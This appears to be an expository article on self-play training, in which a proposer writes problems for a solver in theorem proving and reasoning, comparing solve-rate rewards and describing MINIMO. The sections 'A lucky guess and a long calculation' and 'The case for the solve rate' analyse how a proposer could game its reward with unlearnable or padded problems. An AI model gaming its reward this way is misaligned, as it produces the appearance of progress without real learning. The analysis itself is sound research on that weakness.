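# Self-posed problems in self-play theorem proving and reasoning

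## How a system sets its own problems

Most AI systems that learn to prove theorems or write programs train on problems that people have collected, such as competition questions, textbook exercises and statements from libraries of formal mathematics. A smaller group of systems write their own problems. In these systems, a proposer writes a problem, a solver makes several attempts at it, and a program called the verifier checks which attempts are correct. Training then makes the solver more likely to produce attempts like those that passed, and the proposer more likely to produce problems that are hard but possible for the solver.

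Self-play is training in which a system supplies its own opponent or problems. The kind described here is asymmetric because one part, the proposer, sets problems and the other, the solver, tries to solve them. When the problems are mathematical statements, researchers usually call the proposer a conjecturer and the solver a prover. Some papers on language models call the proposer a challenger. The two parts can be separate neural networks or one network given different instructions for each role.

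### One round of the loop

Take arithmetic with two rules for addition, where S(m) means the number after m: n + 0 = n, and n + S(m) = S(n + m). Suppose the proposer writes the statement "for every number n, 0 + n = n". The first rule does not apply directly, because the zero is on the left. The solver makes eight attempts, the same number per problem as in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026). Five try to rewrite 0 + n with the first rule and get stuck. One relies on a + b = b + a, which has not been proved yet. The other two use induction. They get 0 + 0 = 0 from the first rule, then assume 0 + m = m and derive 0 + S(m) = S(0 + m) = S(m). The verifier accepts only these two, so the solve rate (the share of attempts that the verifier accepts) is 2/8, or 25%.

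The solver now trains on the two accepted proofs, which makes it more likely to try induction on similar statements. The proposer receives a reward because the solver succeeded on some attempts but not all. Had the proposer written 2 + 1 = 0, all eight attempts would have failed and neither part would have gained anything. Had it written 2 + 1 = 3, which takes two rewrites, all eight would probably have passed and the solver would have had nothing to learn. Systems use different formulas to turn a solve rate into a reward, but a typical one gives no reward when every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Over later rounds the solver gets better at induction, its success rate on 0 + n = n approaches eight out of eight, and the proposer has to find harder statements to keep receiving rewards.

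### Proofs, checkers and training

A formal proof is written in a strict language in which every step applies a stated rule to something already established. Ordinary mathematical writing skips most of those steps and leaves the reader to fill them in. A proof checker, such as Lean or Isabelle, is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. A prover in Lean writes tactics, which are short commands that each transform the current goal. As Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) explain in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, the choice of tactics at each step is infinite, because a tactic may need an expression that appears nowhere in the problem, such as the particular number that makes a "there exists an x" true. Checking can also be slow. In early trials for *STP* (2025), a self-play prover, Dong and Ma found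 that Lean took about twice as long to check the proofs as the model took to write them, until they added a penalty for slow ones. A proof checker can confirm that a statement follows from the axioms, but not that it was worth proving. Other kinds of problem need other verifiers, such as the Python interpreter that Zhao, Wu and colleagues use for the coding tasks in *Absolute Zero* (2025).

Reinforcement learning scores a system's actions with a number called the reward and makes the actions that led to high reward more probable. In expert iteration, a simpler related method, the model samples many attempts, the verifier picks out the correct ones, and the model retrains on those before sampling again. The name comes from *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), in which a fast neural network learned to play the board game Hex by imitating a slow tree search, the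 expert. The improved network then guided the next search. Polu and colleagues applied the method in Lean. They retrained their model over eight rounds on proofs it had found for about 25,000 library statements, and its success rate on held-out statements, with one search each, rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. When the reward can only be one or zero, the two methods are nearly the same. The reinforcement learning rule that Bailey and colleagues used amounts to raising the probability of every accepted proof, on problems that the solver gets right at most half the time.

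Most current systems start from a pretrained language model, a network already trained on a very large body of writing to predict how text continues. Polu and colleagues trained their model on 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of web pages and 72 billion of mathematical material before training it on Lean proofs. Such a model can reproduce notation, well-known theorems and common proof moves from the start, so a proposer built on it can write meaningful statements in the first round, and a solver has some chance of proving them. MINIMO, the system in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024), instead starts from a randomly initialized network and a list of axioms.

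A pretrained model can still often produce unusable output in the first rounds. When Bailey and colleagues first used their starting prover as a conjecturer, only 51.5% of its output was in the required format. Pretraining makes results harder to interpret, because an improvement after self-play may be a new skill or one the model learned in pretraining but seldom used.

### Why people want such systems

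Formal mathematics is scarce. Poesia and colleagues say the ProofPile, which combines the libraries of five proof assistants, contains about 500 megabytes of formal proofs, while GitHub has terabytes of Python code. Expert iteration can use statements without proofs, but the supply of statements is also limited. Dong and Ma argue that a model is unlikely to learn college-level techniques from high-school problems, and that there are probably too few open problems to train a model that could solve others. Zhao and colleagues raise a more speculative concern, that a system more capable than people might learn little from tasks set by people. These arguments are theoretical, but researchers have observed what happens when a model trains for a long time on one fixed collection.

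LeanWorkbook is a collection of about 89,000 Lean statements without proofs. Dong and Ma cite an earlier expert-iteration run on it in which 98.5% of the computation produced no proof, although the model had proved only 13.2% of the statements. In their own results, a model that had proved about 11.4% of the collection generated 2.5 million proofs for the remaining statements, and only 131 were correct, roughly one in 19,000. Expert iteration cannot learn from failed attempts, so training nearly stalls while most of the collection is still unsolved. By contrast, the prover in STP found proofs for at least 47% of the conjectures that the system generated. That figure alone is weak evidence of progress, because a system that generated only trivial statements such as 2 + 1 = 3 would have a higher success rate. Stronger evidence is that STP ended with proofs for 28.5% of LeanWorkbook and pulled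 ahead of expert iteration when both had generated the same number of proofs.

Polu and colleagues had earlier tried a partial solution, in which they gave a model extra statements of graded difficulty and it progressed from the easier ones to the harder ones. Some statements came from a hand-written generator of inequalities, and people picked the others. They suggested that continuous self-improvement in formal mathematics might reduce to generating such sets of statements, which is the work a proposer is meant to automate.

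In chess and Go, as Poesia and colleagues point out, the rules fix the starting position and determine who wins. A program that plays against itself also always faces an opponent of its own strength, so its challenges get harder as it improves. In mathematics, the statement to be proved corresponds to the starting position, and a checker can verify a proof as reliably as the rules determine checkmate. But the axioms do not specify which statement to work on, so mathematicians choose for themselves. Polu and colleagues note that when a statement is too hard, a prover has no obvious way to turn it into easier ones to practise on first.

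Adding a proposer brings back something like an opponent, although "opponent" is slightly misleading. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) describes the prover and conjecturer as asymmetric but cooperative, whereas most self-play theory deals with zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A proposer benefits when the solver fails some of the time, but not when it fails every time.

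### Where the idea comes from

Agents that invent their own questions are older than language models. *POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) describes a system that Jürgen Schmidhuber built between 1997 and 2002, in which two modules competed. Either module could propose an experiment, written as a small program, and bet on its result. The other could decline or bet the opposite way. If it accepted the bet, the system ran the experiment and moved the stake from the loser to the winner. Once both modules could predict an experiment's result, neither could win by betting on it, so both had a reason to look for new experiments.

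PowerPlay drops the betting and searches for pairs of a new task and a change to the solver. It accepts a pair only if the old solver cannot do the task, the changed solver can, and the changed solver still does every earlier task. The search takes the first pair that passes, which favours simple tasks. Schmidhuber lists this greediness as a drawback because a run of easy tasks may delay learning hard ones. He also warns that practice on self-made tasks may not help with tasks from outside, and might even slow the search for their solutions.

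Bailey and colleagues trace asymmetric self-play in its present form to work on navigation and control, above all to Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) and their *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*. Two controllers named Alice and Bob take turns running the same agent in a simulated world. Alice acts for a while and stops. Bob then has to undo what she did or, if the world resets, to repeat it. Their rewards depend on time:

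R_B = −γ · t_B

R_A = γ · max(0, t_B − t_A)

Here t_A is the number of steps Alice took before stopping, t_B is the number Bob needed, and γ is a scaling constant. If Bob fails, t_B is the number of steps left in the episode after Alice stopped. With the settings of their grid-world experiment (80 steps, γ = 0.1), Alice's reward is 1.5 if she takes 5 steps and Bob takes 20. If Bob fails, her reward is 7 if she took 5 steps but only 2 if she took 30. Alice therefore gets the most reward when Bob fails a short task, so her best policy is to find the simplest task that he cannot yet do.

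Rewarding Alice when Bob fails is safe here because Alice sets a task by carrying it out. In an environment that resets, Bob can always succeed by repeating her actions. The version in which he undoes her actions is only for environments where they are reversible or nearly reversible. A system that proposes theorems can state one it has not proved, which may be false. This is a good reason for later systems to give no reward for a problem that no attempt solves.

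Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that, in small worlds with deterministic moves, the contest teaches Bob the shortest route between any two states. Suppose that neither controller can improve while the other stays fixed. Alice then gets no reward, because a positive reward would mean that Bob took longer than she did and could improve by switching to the shortest route. If Bob were still slow between some pair of states, Alice could get a reward by setting that task and taking the shortest route herself, which would contradict the previous step. The argument requires a separate table entry for every pair of states, and it requires starting points that cover the whole world. These conditions have no obvious counterpart among mathematical statements.

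In experiments in a grid world with a light switch, a key and a door, Alice's tasks grew from touching one object to two and then three, while an Alice who acted at random never involved more than one. Bob's real task was to turn on the light, open the door and reach a flag. How much the practice helped him depended on how closely it resembled that task. When only 30% of practice episodes began with the light off, undoing Alice's actions prepared Bob well, because he often had to turn the light back on. Repeating her actions did poorly in the same setting.

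Alice can only set tasks that she has already carried out. *Learning with AMIGo* (Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2020) removed that restriction by using a teacher network that sets goals without acting. Each goal is a square on a grid whose contents the student must change before the episode ends. The teacher gains a fixed amount if the student takes at least a threshold number of steps to succeed, and loses a fixed amount if the student needs fewer steps or fails. The threshold rises by one each time the student meets it ten times in a row. On some of the hardest of the six test tasks, AMIGo was the only method compared that earned any reward from the environment. The teacher also received a reward whenever the student completed the real task, so an outside goal influenced its choices. Poesia and colleagues describe MINIMO as conceptually close to AMIGo, with the large difference that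 AMIGo has a finite set of squares to choose from, all of them valid goals, whereas a formal theory has infinitely many possible conjectures.

### What a good problem might be

A problem can be well-posed, correctly answered, learnable, new, useful or interesting, and none of these properties guarantees the next. The statement 2 + 1 = 0 is well-posed because it follows the grammar and uses only defined terms, but it has no correct proof. Without an exact checker, the system can also accept a wrong answer to a well-posed question. The solver proves 2 + 1 = 3 correctly every time, so it learns nothing from it. It proves 0 + n = n in two of eight attempts, which makes that statement learnable. The statement 0 + k = k is equally learnable, but it only renames the variable, so a proposer that writes both has produced one problem.

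A statement such as (0 + n) + (0 + (0 + n)) = n + n may be new, but proving it gives a solver little practice beyond handling brackets. Bailey and colleagues saw a more elaborate version of this problem in long training runs, where a conjecturer rewarded only for solve rates drifted towards convoluted statements that did not help the solver with anything else. They measured usefulness against a fixed set of target problems, chosen from outside the loop, that they wanted the system to solve eventually. Even a useful problem may interest nobody, such as a routine lemma that fills a gap in one proof and never comes up again. Interest is the hardest of these qualities to define, but mathematicians rely on it whenever they choose a conjecture without a particular target in mind.

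## Learnable difficulty

In the example above, 0 + n = n counted as learnable because the solver proved it in two of eight attempts. That success rate describes the solver before it trains on the statement. Measuring learning directly would also require testing the solver after training. Proposers usually receive only a score computed from the earlier attempts, and how well that score predicts learning depends on the formula, the number of attempts and the kind of problem.

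### Learning progress

Learning progress is the solver's performance after training on a problem minus its performance before. Write θ for the solver's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), θ′ for its parameters after training on a problem x, and P_D for its average success rate on a set of problems D. Then

LP(x, D) = P_D(θ′) − P_D(θ)

The definition needs D because learning progress depends on which problems are used to measure it. Suppose the solver trains on its two proofs of 0 + n = n. If D contains only that statement, progress may be large, but the solver could have achieved it by memorizing a proof. If D contains other statements that need induction, such as (a + b) + c = a + (b + c), an improvement means that something the solver learned carried over to them. If D consists of geometry problems, progress is probably close to zero. It can also be negative, since training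 on one kind of problem sometimes makes a model worse at another. Learning progress also depends on the starting solver and the amount of training, so it isn't a property of the problem alone.

*CompassPlay* (2026) uses almost the same definition, with a loss in place of the success rate. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the correct solutions of a set of reference problems. A problem's benefit is how much a small training step on it reduces this loss. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) sets a more demanding ideal, the sequence of problems that gives the highest test performance at the end of training. Even an exact measure of learning progress is a simplification by that standard, because a problem with no immediate effect may prepare the solver for a later one.

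A system could measure learning progress directly by training a copy of the solver on x and testing it on D before and after, but random variation in the results would make small gains hard to detect. If the solver succeeds about half the time and makes 1,000 attempts at problems in D before training and 1,000 after, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. Training on one problem is likely to change the rate by much less than that. The system would also have to repeat the measurement for each problem, and Dong and Ma generated 3.6 million conjectures.

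SOAR reduces the compute needed per problem by training a copy of the model on a group of problems and giving the whole group one reward. *CompassPlay* reports a single run of a SOAR reimplementation. Each outer step needed 16 separate training runs, and 256 candidate problems shared two to four distinct reward values. Twenty steps took 109 GPU-hours.

### Stand-ins computed from the solve rate

Most systems use the solve rate s instead, which they get from attempts that the solver makes anyway. Zhao and colleagues describe their learnability reward as the improvement to expect in the model after it trains on a task, but they do not specify the problems on which it should improve. The formula they use is

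r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

The paper's explanation that tasks of "moderate difficulty" earn the most reward does not quite match its formula, which gives the highest reward to a task that the solver gets right exactly once. With eight attempts, that reward is 7/8.

Dong and Ma filter conjectures by solve rate instead of scoring them. A conjecture can join the conjecturer's training data only if its solve rate is above 0 and at most 1/4. They call these conjectures "barely provable" and expect training on them to raise the difficulty from round to round. The prover trains on proofs of statements with a solve rate below 1/2, so a conjecture with a rate of 3/8 can be used to train the prover but not the conjecturer.

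A third formula peaks at one half. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, reward their challenger with

r = 1 − 2|p̂ − 1/2|

before subtracting a penalty for repetition. Although p̂ looks like a solve rate, R-Zero has no exact checker. The solver gives ten answers, and p̂ is the share that match the most common one, whether or not it is correct. The score therefore never reaches zero at the hard end. If all ten answers differ, p̂ is 0.1 and the reward is 0.2. A separate filter then keeps such questions out of the solver's training data, which includes a question only if between three and seven answers agree. *V-Zero* (2026), a system for questions about images, has a similar band from 0.3 to 0.8, while *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) keeps R-Zero's formula and adds a reward for disagreement among several solvers.

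The fourth stand-in is s(1 − s), which *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) calls learnability. It is the variance of a reward that is one for a pass and zero for a fail. Researchers have used it to choose among existing problems, but a proposer could also receive it as a reward. The table compares the four stand-ins, assuming that the solve rate equals the solver's chance of success and that p̂ in R-Zero's formula is a true solve rate.

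| Stand-in | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − s, zero at both ends (Absolute Zero) | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| s above 0 and up to 1/4 (STP) | selected | selected | rejected | rejected |
| 1 − 2\|s − 1/2\| (R-Zero) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| s(1 − s) (variance) | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The scores differ most for a problem that the solver gets right one time in ten. It has the highest score in the first row, but in the last two it scores no higher than a problem the solver has nearly mastered. Those two rows rank problems in the same order, although the variance falls more slowly near the middle. At a success rate of 0.25, the variance is still three quarters of its maximum, compared with half for R-Zero's formula.

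Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, replaced Absolute Zero's proposer reward with one that peaks at one half, and final validation accuracy fell by 2%. They concluded that R-Zero's gains with the same formula must come from other parts of that system. The test covered only one framework and small models, and a difference this small does not settle which formula is better. The proposer's reward may also matter little in Absolute Zero, since overall accuracy fell by only 1.4 points when Zhao and colleagues did not train the proposer.

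### Why the variance tracks the training signal

The argument for s(1 − s) starts from how reinforcement learning uses a reward. Many methods subtract the average reward on a problem from the reward for each attempt at it, and call the difference the advantage. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If the chance of success is p, a successful attempt has an advantage of 1 − p and a failed one has an advantage of −p.

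If four of eight attempts succeed, every advantage is +0.5 or −0.5, and their sizes add up to 4. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is 0.875 and each of the seven failures has −0.125, so the sizes add up to 1.75. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the problem does not change the model. In general, for a success rate p, the average size of the advantages is 2p(1 − p) and their average square is p(1 − p), which is their variance.

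Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method R-Zero uses, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(p(1 − p)). The average size of the advantage becomes 2√(p(1 − p)). This still peaks at p = 1/2, as *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* points out, but the peak is much flatter. A problem that the solver gets right 10% of the time provides 60% of the largest possible signal, compared with 36% without the division.

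A large signal only means that the model changes a lot, not that it improves. To connect the signal with improvement, Huang and colleagues and *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rely on a theoretical lower bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current solver and the best solver that training could produce. This divergence measures how far apart the two solvers' probability distributions are. Huang and colleagues state that it is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where the temperature β controls how strongly training keeps the model from concentrating on the rewarded answers.

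The divergence need not peak at p = 0.5 just because its lower bound does. In the usual version of the theory, the best solver multiplies the probability of every correct answer by e^(1/β) and then rescales. The divergence is then ln(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β. With β = 0.1, this is about 4.3 for p = 0.5 and 6.7 for p = 0.1, so the solver is further from the best solver on the harder problem. The value at p = 0.5 is also below the stated bound of 12.5, so under this definition the inequality cannot hold at every temperature.

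*LearnAlign* (2025) interprets p(1 − p) more informally as the expected improvement, where p is how often the model sees a correct example and 1 − p is how much room it has to improve. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* cautions that an earlier proof of this link needs a very simplified setting with strong assumptions.

A toy model illustrates the effect of such assumptions. In it, a single number θ determines the solver's chance of success on one problem, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). A small increase in θ raises p by p(1 − p) times that increase, and a reinforcement learning step of size η raises θ by ηp(1 − p) on average. The step therefore improves p by about ηp²(1 − p)², which is largest at p = 1/2.

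The best difficulty changes if the solver trains only on accepted proofs. Dong and Ma weight each proof in inverse proportion to the number of accepted proofs of the same statement, so before their other adjustments every solved statement has the same total weight. In the toy model, θ then rises by η(1 − p) whenever at least one attempt succeeds. The improvement is about ηp(1 − p)², which is largest at p = 1/3. This gives some support to Dong and Ma's preference for harder conjectures in STP. But both calculations take D to be the problem the solver has just practised, so neither shows whether practice helps on other problems.

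### How the number of attempts sets the difficulty

A system observes only s, the success rate over n attempts, rather than p itself. The difference matters a great deal for Absolute Zero's reward. The following calculation is not taken from any paper. It uses Zhao and colleagues' formula and assumes that the attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success.

The average of 1 − s over all possible outcomes is 1 − p. This average includes a reward of 1 for the case in which every attempt fails, but the formula sets that reward to 0. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so that amount has to come off. The case in which every attempt succeeds needs no correction, because 1 − s is already zero. The expected reward is therefore

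E[r] = (1 − p) − (1 − p)^n

Put q = 1 − p, so that the expected reward is q − q^n. Its slope with respect to q is 1 − nq^(n−1), which is zero at q = n^(−1/(n−1)). The reward therefore peaks at

p = 1 − n^(−1/(n−1))

| Attempts | p = 0.1 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | Peak at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.09 | p = 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.10 | p ≈ 0.26 |
| 32 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.10 | p ≈ 0.11 |

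With two attempts, the expected reward equals the variance, p(1 − p). With eight, a problem at p = 0.1 has a slightly lower average reward than one at p = 0.5, because all eight attempts at the harder problem fail 43% of the time. With 32, a complete failure is rare and the harder problem has a much higher average reward. Raising the number of attempts from 8 to 32 measures solve rates more accurately, but it also shifts the highest expected reward from problems with a success chance of about 26% to problems with a success chance of about 11%. Two systems that use the same reward formula but different numbers of attempts can therefore train their proposers towards quite different problems.

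The formulas that peak at one half do not shift in this way when s is a true solve rate. With n attempts, the measured value of s(1 − s) averages (n − 1)/n times the true variance, so a small number of attempts lowers the curve without moving its peak. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* gives the standard correction, multiplying by n/(n − 1). STP's limits stay fixed, but a conjecture's measured solve rate can fall on the wrong side of them by chance. With eight attempts, a conjecture with a true solve rate of 50% would land in the band up to 1/4 in 14% of cases. One with a true rate of 10% would miss the band 47% of the time, mostly because no attempt succeeded.

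Some systems predict solve rates to save computation on attempts, which introduces another source of error. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) points out that a predicted rate of one half may come from a predictor that cannot tell very easy questions from very hard ones. If half the questions in a group are always solved and the other half never are, the average solve rate of one half makes the group look ideal, but none of its questions produces any training signal. Goldilocks therefore trains its selector to predict how much the rewards for a question's attempts will vary.

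### A lucky guess and a long calculation

Suppose a proposer writes a program that scrambles a 64-character string through thousands of rounds of arithmetic and prints a single bit. The solver must give the output for a particular string. The verifier can compute the answer by running the program, but the solver cannot carry out that many rounds in its response, so it has to guess. It will be right half the time, and practicing on more strings will not improve its accuracy.

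Absolute Zero checks that a program runs, avoids certain packages and gives the same output when run twice. A program that scrambles its input using plain arithmetic could pass all three checks. With eight attempts, its expected reward is 0.50, and the highest possible expected reward is 0.65. Under either formula that peaks at a solve rate of one half, no problem has a higher expected score than this one.

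The solver learns nothing general from this problem. A successful attempt differs from a failed one only by luck, so training just raises the probability of one answer to one string. Learning progress may be as much as 50 percentage points if D contains only that string, but it is zero if D contains new strings. This is why progress is measured on problems other than the one in training.

Moving the reward's peak does not remove the weakness, because the proposer can change the number of possible answers. A scrambled question with four equally likely answers has p = 0.25, almost exactly the solve rate at which Absolute Zero's reward peaks with eight attempts. With 32 attempts, nine or ten possible answers would put p near the peak. Theorem proving gives some protection, since a guess has to be a complete proof. But a prover could prove "some number has a scrambled bit equal to 1" by naming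 a number and letting the checker do the calculation, which would work for about half of all numbers.

The other thought experiment does not depend on luck. A problem starts from a number and gives 135 instructions, each of which adds or subtracts a single digit. The solver carries out each instruction correctly 99% of the time, and one error makes the final answer wrong, so its chance of a correct answer is 0.99^135, or about 0.26. In Absolute Zero, a problem with one such instruction would earn an average reward of 0.01. The problem with 135 would earn 0.65, the highest average possible with eight attempts, even though the solver already knows how to do every step.

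The solver may learn something from this problem, unlike the scrambled string. If training halves the rate of slips to 0.5%, the chance of success on the same chain rises from 26% to 51%, and the solver has become better at any long calculation. But the proposer can restore its reward by writing a chain of 271 instructions, and it can keep lengthening the chain without ever introducing a new idea. This counts as progress if D consists of long sums, but probably not if D consists of theorems that need an unfamiliar construction.

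This makes a rise in difficulty hard to interpret. Chae and colleagues took 800 questions from different stages of Absolute Zero's training and had two models answer each one eight times. Later questions had lower solve rates and drew longer responses. Chae and colleagues associate longer responses with better reasoning, but ever longer chains of easy steps would also produce both results.

An induction proof, a guess among four options and a chain of 135 sums can all have a solve rate of about 1/4, so a reward based only on solve rate would be the same for all three. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, describes uncertainty alone as an "indirect and often unreliable proxy" for learning to use tools. *CompassPlay* instead rewards a problem based on the direction in which it would change the solver.

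### The case for the solve rate

The solve rate is practical because it adds almost no computation. Training already requires the checked attempts, so the reward takes only a count and a subtraction. It also needs no reference problems. A measure of learning progress requires someone to choose the reference problems D, which is awkward in a system meant to work without outside tasks.

The score also changes as the solver improves, unlike a fixed ranking by length or school grade. Such rankings may not match what is hard for a particular model even before it improves.

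The strongest argument for considering solve rates concerns problems that the solver almost always or almost never solves. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* shows that, in methods that compare attempts at the same problem, a problem whose attempts all give the same result contributes nothing to the update. Its own contribution to learning progress is therefore zero, whatever D contains. According to *Goldilocks RL*, if the solve rate is p, the chance that G attempts all give the same result is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight attempts, that chance is under 1% at p = 0.5 but 92% at p = 0.01. A proposer that ignored solve rates could easily use most of the solver's attempts on problems that are almost never solved. In R-Zero, removing the difficulty filter lowered accuracy, but the filter also discards ambiguous questions, which may explain part of the drop.

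The thought experiments describe strategies a proposer could gain from, but training may never lead it to them. A pretrained model starts by writing problems like the ones people write, and it would have to produce a scrambled string by chance before a reward could reinforce doing so. Huang and colleagues give their challenger only five updates in each iteration and penalize it for moving far from its previous version. The risk is probably greater in longer runs. Dong and Ma trained for more than 50 iterations, compared with five for MINIMO, and write that the longer training required them to design the conjecturer's reward carefully to keep its conjectures varied and relevant.

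## Conjectures from axioms alone

Unlike the systems built on pretrained language models, MINIMO starts with no human mathematics beyond a list of axioms. It learns from its own attempts which statements it can prove and how to prove them, so any skill it gains must come from the axioms, the search and the training.

Poesia and colleagues ran MINIMO separately on propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "implies"), arithmetic and group theory. A group is a collection of elements with an operation that combines any two of them, an identity element e that leaves every element unchanged, and an inverse g⁻¹ for each element g that combines with it to give e. Their group axioms also include commutativity, the rule that the order of combination makes no difference, so the system worked on commutative groups and had an extra rule to use in proofs.

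### Writing only well-formed statements

An untrained network writing one symbol at a time would almost never produce a meaningful statement. MINIMO avoids this with constrained decoding, in which a program finds the allowed continuations at each point and the network chooses only among those. The program relies on types. In dependent type theory, the kind of formal language that MINIMO and Lean use, every expression has a type. Zero is a natural number, a plus sign takes two natural numbers and gives another, and an equals sign takes two expressions of the same type and gives a proposition.

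Suppose the network is writing a conjecture about arithmetic. The program requires a proposition, so the network can start with an equation, an implication or a "for all" statement. If it starts an equation between numbers, the left side must be a number, so it can pick zero, a successor or a sum, but not another equation. A sum has two gaps, and each must also be filled with a number. The network might fill them with 2 and 1 and put 0 on the right side, which gives 2 + 1 = 0.

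This method guarantees that every conjecture MINIMO generates is well-formed, even in the first round, but not that it is true. Training doesn't need to teach the network grammar, so all of it can go toward adjusting the parameters that affect which statement the network generates.

### One network for conjecturing and proving

The same network guides the proof search. MINIMO works in a theorem-proving environment introduced in *Peano* (2022), where the set of valid actions at any point is finite. An untrained network can search this set much more easily than Lean's infinite choice of tactics, because it can try the available actions and see where they lead.

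MINIMO explores these actions with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. The search builds a tree whose root is the conjecture and whose branches are possible proof steps. The network supplies a policy, which gives each available step a probability, and a value, which estimates how promising a partial proof is. The search repeatedly follows a promising branch, extends it and uses the result to choose where to look next. It stops when it finds a proof or uses up its budget.

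Most of the systems in the previous section measure difficulty by counting how many separate attempts succeed. MINIMO needs only one successful search. Once it has a proof with k steps, it computes the log-likelihood of that proof under the policy:

log P(proof) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_k

Here p₁ is the probability the policy gave to the first step, p₂ to the second, and so on. A very negative total means that the policy would have been unlikely to produce the proof without search. The total gives a graded measure of difficulty even for a conjecture that the system tries only once.

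MINIMO then sorts the proofs by log-likelihood. It labels the least likely 10% hard, the most likely 50% trivial and the remaining 40% easy. The network trains on the conjectures together with their labels, and in the next round the system prompts it to generate hard ones. The network learns what a hard conjecture looks like from the labeled examples, without a reward formula like those of Absolute Zero or R-Zero.

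These labels are relative. As the prover improves, a statement that was hard in one round may become easy in the next, so the conjecturer's target changes. But the labels don't show whether a whole batch was too easy, because even a round in which every proof was obvious would have a hardest tenth.

The log-likelihood also mixes two kinds of difficulty, the length of a proof and the improbability of its steps. A three-step proof in which the policy gave each step a probability of 0.1 has a log-likelihood of 3 × ln 0.1, or about −6.9. A 20-step proof in which every step had a probability of 0.7 comes to about −7.1, so MINIMO would rank it as slightly harder. Yet the short proof may contain an unfamiliar idea, while the long one consists of steps that the policy already favours.

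### Proofs from failed searches

In the arithmetic example at the start, the false statement 2 + 1 = 0 gave neither part of the system anything to learn. Poesia and colleagues use the same statement to show how a failed search can still be useful. While trying to reach 0, the prover applies the rules for addition and finds that 2 + 1 = S(2 + 0) = S(2) = 3, which is a complete proof of a different statement, 2 + 1 = 3.

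Hindsight relabelling treats a statement derived during proof search as if it had been the goal. The steps that led to it become training examples for the prover, and the statement itself, labelled with a difficulty computed from its proof, becomes a training example for the conjecturer. One search tree can contain many such statements, because each branch may derive several facts.

An untrained conjecturer cannot distinguish true statements from false ones, so it would learn nothing from much of the early search without relabelling. The relabelled statements are always true, because the prover has derived them. They can be as easy as 2 + 1 = 3, but since they are whatever the search happened to derive, a few may be harder than any statement the conjecturer would have proposed and the prover would have proved.

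When Poesia and colleagues turned relabelling off, the system collapsed to easy conjectures, probably because an agent that learns only from completed proofs sees mostly statements that a weak prover can already handle. Even the hardest tenth of these statements are easy, so a conjecturer that imitates them is unlikely to produce harder ones. A reward or label for difficulty may therefore not be enough to produce difficult problems, and the system also needs examples from beyond its present range.

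### Five rounds of training

Each run lasted five rounds. In every round the network wrote 200 conjectures, and the prover could use up to 1,000 search expansions on each. Poesia and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

Over the rounds, conjectures became harder by the log-likelihood measure and their proofs became longer. In group theory the average proof grew from 2.67 steps to 5. This is a real change, since the system started from random parameters and the prover had to find the longer proofs within the same search budget. But if the probability of a typical step had stayed the same, the extra steps alone would have made the average log-likelihood about 1.9 times as negative, so neither figure shows that the individual steps took more insight.

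The better evidence comes from human-written theorems that the system never used in training. For propositional logic, Poesia and colleagues took theorems from Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook *Introduction to Metamathematics*. The paper's main text gives the number as 35, but the appendix lists 30. For arithmetic, they used ten levels of the Natural Number Game, an online game in which players learn Lean by proving basic facts about numbers. The agents solved more of both sets as they trained on their own conjectures. The paper plots the success rates without giving percentages.

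These gains show that practice on self-made statements carried over to statements the agents had not made. However, the tests are small. Solving one more level of the Natural Number Game raises an agent's success rate by ten percentage points, and the results are averaged over only three seeds. The textbook theorems and game levels also come from the early parts of their subjects, where proofs need few earlier results, so a system can do well on them without being able to build up a theory.

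### A theorem with four extra identities

Poesia and colleagues acknowledge that the harder conjectures were mostly longer ones. Their final example from group theory is

if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²)))

The statement is true, and it looks as though it might express a fact about inverses and squares. The proof starts from the right side, where the assumption lets us replace (g⁻¹)² with e to get e(e(ee)). Since ee = e, this reduces to e(ee) and then to ee, which is the left side.

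The argument doesn't depend on the inverse or the square in (g⁻¹)², because for any element x, if e = x then e² = e(e(ex)). Multiplying by the identity element e changes nothing, so we can remove one e from the left side of the conclusion and three from the right. The theorem then becomes "if e = (g⁻¹)², then e = (g⁻¹)²".

The assumption has some mathematical content, since it holds exactly when g² = e, meaning that g is its own inverse. A mathematician might ask what follows if every element of a group has this property. One consequence is that the group must be commutative, a standard exercise with a short but slightly surprising proof. MINIMO could not have discovered that fact here, because its axioms already include commutativity. Its conjecture restates the assumption with added operations that have no effect.

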